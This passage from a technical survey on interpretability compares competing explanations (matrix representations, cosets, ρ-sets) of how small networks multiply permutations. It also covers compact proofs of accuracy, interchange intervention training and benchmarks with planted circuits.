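| Exchanging this subspace changes the answer as the algorithm predicts. | Interchange interventions on inputs of the kind in question. |
| The network needs this subspace to answer this prompt. | The same prompt with the subspace disabled and a stated account of what stays fixed. |
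| The mechanism also operates on other inputs. | Tests on those inputs, or reasons to think that the relevant conditions carry over. |
| This is the only mechanism of its kind. | Elimination of every alternative in a defined class. |

A claim about how a network responds to a single prompt is easier to test than a similar claim about a patient, because the experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one component changed. But an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the component was not involved, since backup components may have taken over.

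An analyst who claims uniqueness must first say which alternatives count and then test all of them. Méloux and colleagues could do this only for tiny networks, and incompatible algorithms still remained. Better controls on the search would not have removed them, because those algorithms fitted without any learned map. XOR has only four possible inputs, so testing new ones was not an option there.

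## Evidence from weights, proofs and networks with known algorithms

Researchers can also study a network's algorithm without fitting a map to its activations. If the network is small enough, they can read every weight. Three groups did this for networks trained on the same mathematical task, and each gave a different account of the algorithm.

The network receives two permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, x and y, and has to identify their product xy. The product is the single permutation that has the same effect as applying y and then x. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. With this product, the permutations form a group, a set in which any two elements combine into another and every element has an inverse that undoes it.

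The network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. For each possible answer z, it computes

score(z) = bias(z) + Σ u(z) · max(0, l(x) + r(y)),

where the sum runs over the units, and it gives the answer with the highest score. Three lists of 120 numbers (l, r and u) therefore describe everything a unit does.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns permutations into matrices. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one that doesn't break up into smaller ones. Their algorithm has three steps:

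1. Look up the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(xy).
3. For each possible answer z, multiply ρ(xy) by the inverse of ρ(z) and add up the diagonal entries of the result.

The trace, which is the sum in the last step, is greatest when the resulting matrix is the identity, and this happens when z = xy. Adding hours on a 12-hour clock works the same way, using rotation matrices. The trace is then 2·cos(30° × (x + y − z)). For 7 + 8, the trace is 2 for the correct answer, 3, compared with 1.73 for 4 and −2 for 9.

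In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two irreps accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. One was the sign, which is 1 for a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The other, the standard irrep, uses 4 × 4 matrices. The lists of input weights could have spanned 120 dimensions but spanned only 17, one for the sign and 16 for the entries of the matrices. When they removed the part of the hidden activations that corresponded to ρ(xy) in the standard irrep, the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, compared with 4.79 for guessing uniformly among the 120 answers.

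Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the sign irrep, where it is just multiplication of 1 and −1. They found that most units respond to cosets instead. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the object in place 5 where it is. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed permutation gives a coset. This subgroup's cosets divide the 120 permutations into five sets of 24, according to where each permutation moves the object in place 5.

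In one of their examples, a unit helps to determine whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose y moves that object to place j, and x moves the object in place k to place 1. The product then moves the object from place 5 to place 1 exactly when j = k. The unit receives 2j − 6 from y and 6 − 2k from x, so its activation is max(0, 2(j − k)). A second unit with the signs reversed computes max(0, 2(k − j)). If either unit is active, the product does not make this move, and the network favours the answers that don't make it. The network can find the product by elimination across the 25 combinations of starting and finishing places.

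Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects. In 126 of them, removing every unit that did not respond to cosets left accuracy unchanged. They also argued that cosets could explain most of the earlier evidence. Weights that are constant on cosets are built from only a few irreps, so irreps would show up in the weights even if the network never multiplied a matrix. The scores would also follow the trace, because the trace rises with the number of cosets that two permutations share. The two accounts can't be restatements of each other, since this group has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps.

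### What both accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described individual units correctly but had not explained how the units work together. (This is not the Wu of Boundless DAS.)

Their account is easiest to picture for three objects, represented by three arrows of length 1 from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. Every permutation of the corners is a rotation or reflection of the plane, so it has a 2 × 2 matrix. These matrices form an irrep, and each one permutes the arrows. Wu and colleagues call such a collection of arrows a ρ-set. They found the corners of a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on permutations of four objects. For five objects, the standard irrep permutes five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

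Each unit belongs to a pair of arrows, v and w, and all units for the same irrep share one further vector d. Up to scaling, the unit's three lists are

l(x) = v · ρ(x)d,  r(y) = −d · ρ(y)w,  u(z) = −v · ρ(z)w.

The network has units for every pair, so we can add up their contributions. Since ρ(x) and ρ(y) only rearrange the arrows, we can relabel the arrows in the sum without changing the total, which becomes

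score(z) = −Σ [v · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)w] · max(0, d · (v − w)).

The inputs now appear only in x⁻¹zy⁻¹, and this is the identity exactly when z = xy.

To see why the right answer scores highest, suppose the products of d with the three arrows of the triangle are 1, 0 and −1 (invented numbers). The factor max(0, d · (v − w)) is then 1 for the first and second arrows, 2 for the first and third, 1 for the second and third, and 0 for all other ordered pairs. For the right answer, the matrix leaves every arrow in place. Two different arrows have a product of −0.5, so the score is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 2. A wrong answer moves some arrows onto others, and an arrow's product with itself is 1, which lowers the score. The answer that swaps the first and third arrows scores −(−0.5 + 2 − 0.5) = −1. The five wrong answers score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1, whatever the inputs are.

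This explains how ReLU units could multiply matrices, which the first account did not. It also fills a gap in the second account, based on cosets, which doesn't specify which l and r the network uses. Many choices besides 2j − 6 and 6 − 2k cancel when j = k, but some of them also nearly cancel when j and k differ, and a network that used those would perform badly. The coset account also doesn't explain why each unit uses a single irrep, even though a function that is constant on cosets usually combines several. Wu and colleagues prove that a list of input weights that uses one irrep and is constant on cosets must have the form they describe.

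Their account also explains why networks learn the standard irrep much more often than another irrep with matrices of the same size, a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for the other, so their complete circuits need 25 and 100 units respectively.

### Interventions that a rival also passes

Stander and colleagues tested their account with interventions on the whole network, such as exchanging the weights for the two inputs. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

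| Intervention | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition with 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU by the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

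Every intervention has the same kind of effect in both columns. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also reduced the loss in both. Stander and colleagues had counted this as evidence for cosets, because the matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect it. Wu and colleagues explain it more simply. ReLU(t) is half of t plus half of |t|, and the contributions from t cancel across the units. Using |t| instead therefore roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of any network that is nearly always right.

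The coset account could have failed these interventions, but passing them gave it little support. However, the comparison depends on a strict reading of "coset". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on addition use approximate cosets, sets that behave somewhat like cosets even when the group has no suitable subgroup. If that is right, both kinds of network may use versions of the same, more abstract algorithm, and the matching columns would be less surprising.

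### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues then compared the explanations using a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. A program called a verifier takes the explanation and the network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy, as a percentage. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the verifier assumes the worst case. The guarantee therefore holds even if the explanation is false, though it may be weak.

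An explanation is better if its guarantee is close to the true accuracy, or if its calculation is much shorter than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes these two criteria as measures of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity.

For the permutation networks, the verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly. It then calculates the margin by which the right answer outscores every other answer in the idealised network. For the ρ-set account, one run is enough, because the margin is the same for every input. Next, the verifier calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones on each input. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right on that input.

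Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects and got these averages:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | – |
| ρ-set account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | – |

The other 45 networks contributed almost nothing to the average of 50.4 per cent. Wu and colleagues inspected them and found that in some, the units did not all share one vector d, while others lacked units for some pairs of arrows. The failed proofs revealed these differences, which both earlier accounts would have missed because all 45 networks still used single irreps and responded to cosets.

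A guarantee of 0 per cent is weaker evidence against the coset account than it appears, because the guarantee also depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Gross and colleagues doubled a guarantee with one improvement in the arithmetic, without changing the explanation.

That study used small transformers that take four numbers from 0 to 63 as input and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues found that the network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The table gives averages over 151 networks.

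| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion |
| Use the separation into attention, copying and a direct path | 95.31% | 2²⁵, about 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹, about 2 million |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 34.9% | 2²¹, about 2 million |

The second proof saves work by considering only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, if the network answers 40 whenever the other number is 5 and whenever it is 12, it must also answer 40 when both are present. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 12 can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. This brings the number of cases closer to 64³ than to 64⁴.

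Compact proofs are limited as a way to choose between algorithms because they guarantee accuracy on ordinary inputs, so an explanation gets no credit for predicting interventions. In the earlier XOR network, the algorithm that counts the inputs lets a verifier check three sums instead of four inputs. The OR-and-AND algorithm offers no shorter proof, although it correctly predicts more interventions. For the permutation networks, the proof does go somewhat beyond outputs, because it compares the hidden activations and output weights of the real and idealised networks.

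### Larger networks

Error bounds grow quickly when a proof assumes the worst case at every step. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, the bound is 10.23, although in practice most of the errors might cancel. Gross and colleagues found this problem within a single layer. They approximated three matrices, each with a small error, and the worst-case error of the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would not help.

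*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to remove another obstacle, the need for a person to write each proof. A crosscoder is a trained dictionary that breaks down the activations of many layers at once into a shared set of features. The paper gives a general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof about the network it describes. For a language model with 33 million parameters, the procedure gave a useful bound on the error within a single MLP layer but no useful guarantee for the whole model.

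Much of the error came from features that act on the same unit together, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. Keeping only the strongest feature at each unit then preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. The researchers say the method is not yet practical for large models.

Other researchers prove less about larger models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism observed on one input to a pretrained transformer. It then proves statements about attention, such as which tokens an attention head attends to most, for all changes to that input within a small fixed bound. This could expose a mechanism that disappears after a slight change. The proofs don't cover inputs outside that bound, and they concern attention patterns, so they would not show which of two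 algorithms uses those patterns.

### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Another approach is to start with an algorithm and build a network that implements it. Researchers can then test an interpretability method on the network, because they already know the right answer.

DAS learns the map while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas interchange intervention training (IIT) fixes the map and trains the weights. In IIT, the researcher chooses which part of the network should hold each variable, and gradient descent adjusts the weights until swapping those parts' activations between inputs gives the outputs the algorithm would give under the same swap. The network also trains on the ordinary task, so it learns to give correct answers using the chosen parts.

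IIT by itself does not ensure that only the chosen parts are involved. Take the XOR network with two AND units, whose score is h1 − h2 − h2′, and suppose a researcher wants only h2 to compute AND. The network already passes every exchange of one variable at a time, although h2′ also affects the answer.

A stricter version, SIIT, also swaps parts that should play no role and penalises any change in the output. This network would fail because, with the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), swapping h2′ lowers the score from 1 to 0 and changes the answer. Moving all the weight to h2, which gives the score h1 − 2·h2, would fix this.

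A researcher can also build the network without training it. The compiler Tracr takes a program in RASP, a small language for operations that transformers can perform, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. Whoever wrote the program knows what each component does. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so a method might succeed on them for reasons that don't apply to trained networks.

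*InterpBench* (2024) combines the two approaches. It uses SIIT to train new transformers to follow the same algorithms as transformers compiled by Tracr, which gives 85 networks with known circuits and weights learned by gradient descent. One more network, with six layers of four attention heads each, follows a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for indirect object identification.

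### Recovering a planted algorithm

An alignment method should find the planted algorithm and reject algorithms that were not planted. The small hand-built networks described earlier show that the second requirement is harder to meet. Alignment tests recovered the designer's variables in the AND and XOR networks. But they also accepted the count in the XOR network and, with an unrestricted map, the false variable p XOR q in the AND network.

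InterpBench makes it possible to check components in larger networks, since its variables occupy whole attention heads and MLP layers. That makes it a natural test for circuit-discovery methods but a weaker one for DAS, which is meant to find variables that share units with others, because a method can find the right head without finding the right direction inside it. Measuring false acceptances also requires running the method with wrong algorithms that give the same answers as the right one. Sun and Toneva also planted several algorithms for one task, but they compared whole networks and did not fit a map to a named algorithm.

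Success on planted networks may not carry over to others. SIIT removes the influence of every component outside the planted circuit, and such components are one reason ordinary networks fit several explanations. A method that works on InterpBench may never have been tested on a network with many perfect mappings, like the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a variable in an isolated location is unlikely to find one that is spread out or duplicated across the network.

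The permutation networks are a useful intermediate case because nobody planted their algorithm, but researchers fully understand the mathematics of the task and can check every input. Even so, two careful groups gave incomplete accounts of the same networks, and the third account fits only 55 of 100 networks.

### Compared with a verified program

A compiled transformer comes closest to Hoare's method, because the compiler derives both the weights and their meaning from one program. IIT also fixes the map in advance, as the designer of the ring buffer did, but gradient descent then finds weights that fit the map only approximately. Researchers measure that fit on sampled exchanges, whereas Hoare's proof covers every state that satisfies the invariant.

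A compact proof covers every input, but it proves only that the network is accurate. It uses the explanation to reach that conclusion, as a program verifier uses an invariant. It is a further inference that the network works as the explanation describes, and this is plausible because a proof this short would be hard to find if the structure were absent.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the same division for groups. Representation theory proves that the matrix algorithm gives the right product, but the finding that trained networks implement it is empirical. Mathematicians are now also trying to prove facts about training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) addresses whether training leads a network to a group's irreps. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a bias toward irreps with smaller matrices. The bias grows with sequence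 length and is slight when the network combines only two elements, which would explain why Chughtai and colleagues had trouble detecting it. It cannot explain why networks favor one of two irreps whose matrices are the same size. The number of arrows in the ρ-set is still the better explanation for that.

*Math for AI safety* cites work by Marchetti and colleagues on a special class of networks for groups. In that class, the function a network computes determines its weights, except for a harmless change of coordinates at each unit. If the weights also meet a further condition, one can read the group's whole multiplication table from them. The result depends on the form of these networks, and the XOR examples show that it does not hold for ReLU networks in general.

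When a proof about the ring buffer fails, the designer can change the code, but Wu and colleagues could only look for a different explanation for the 45 networks that their proof did not cover, because training had already fixed the weights.
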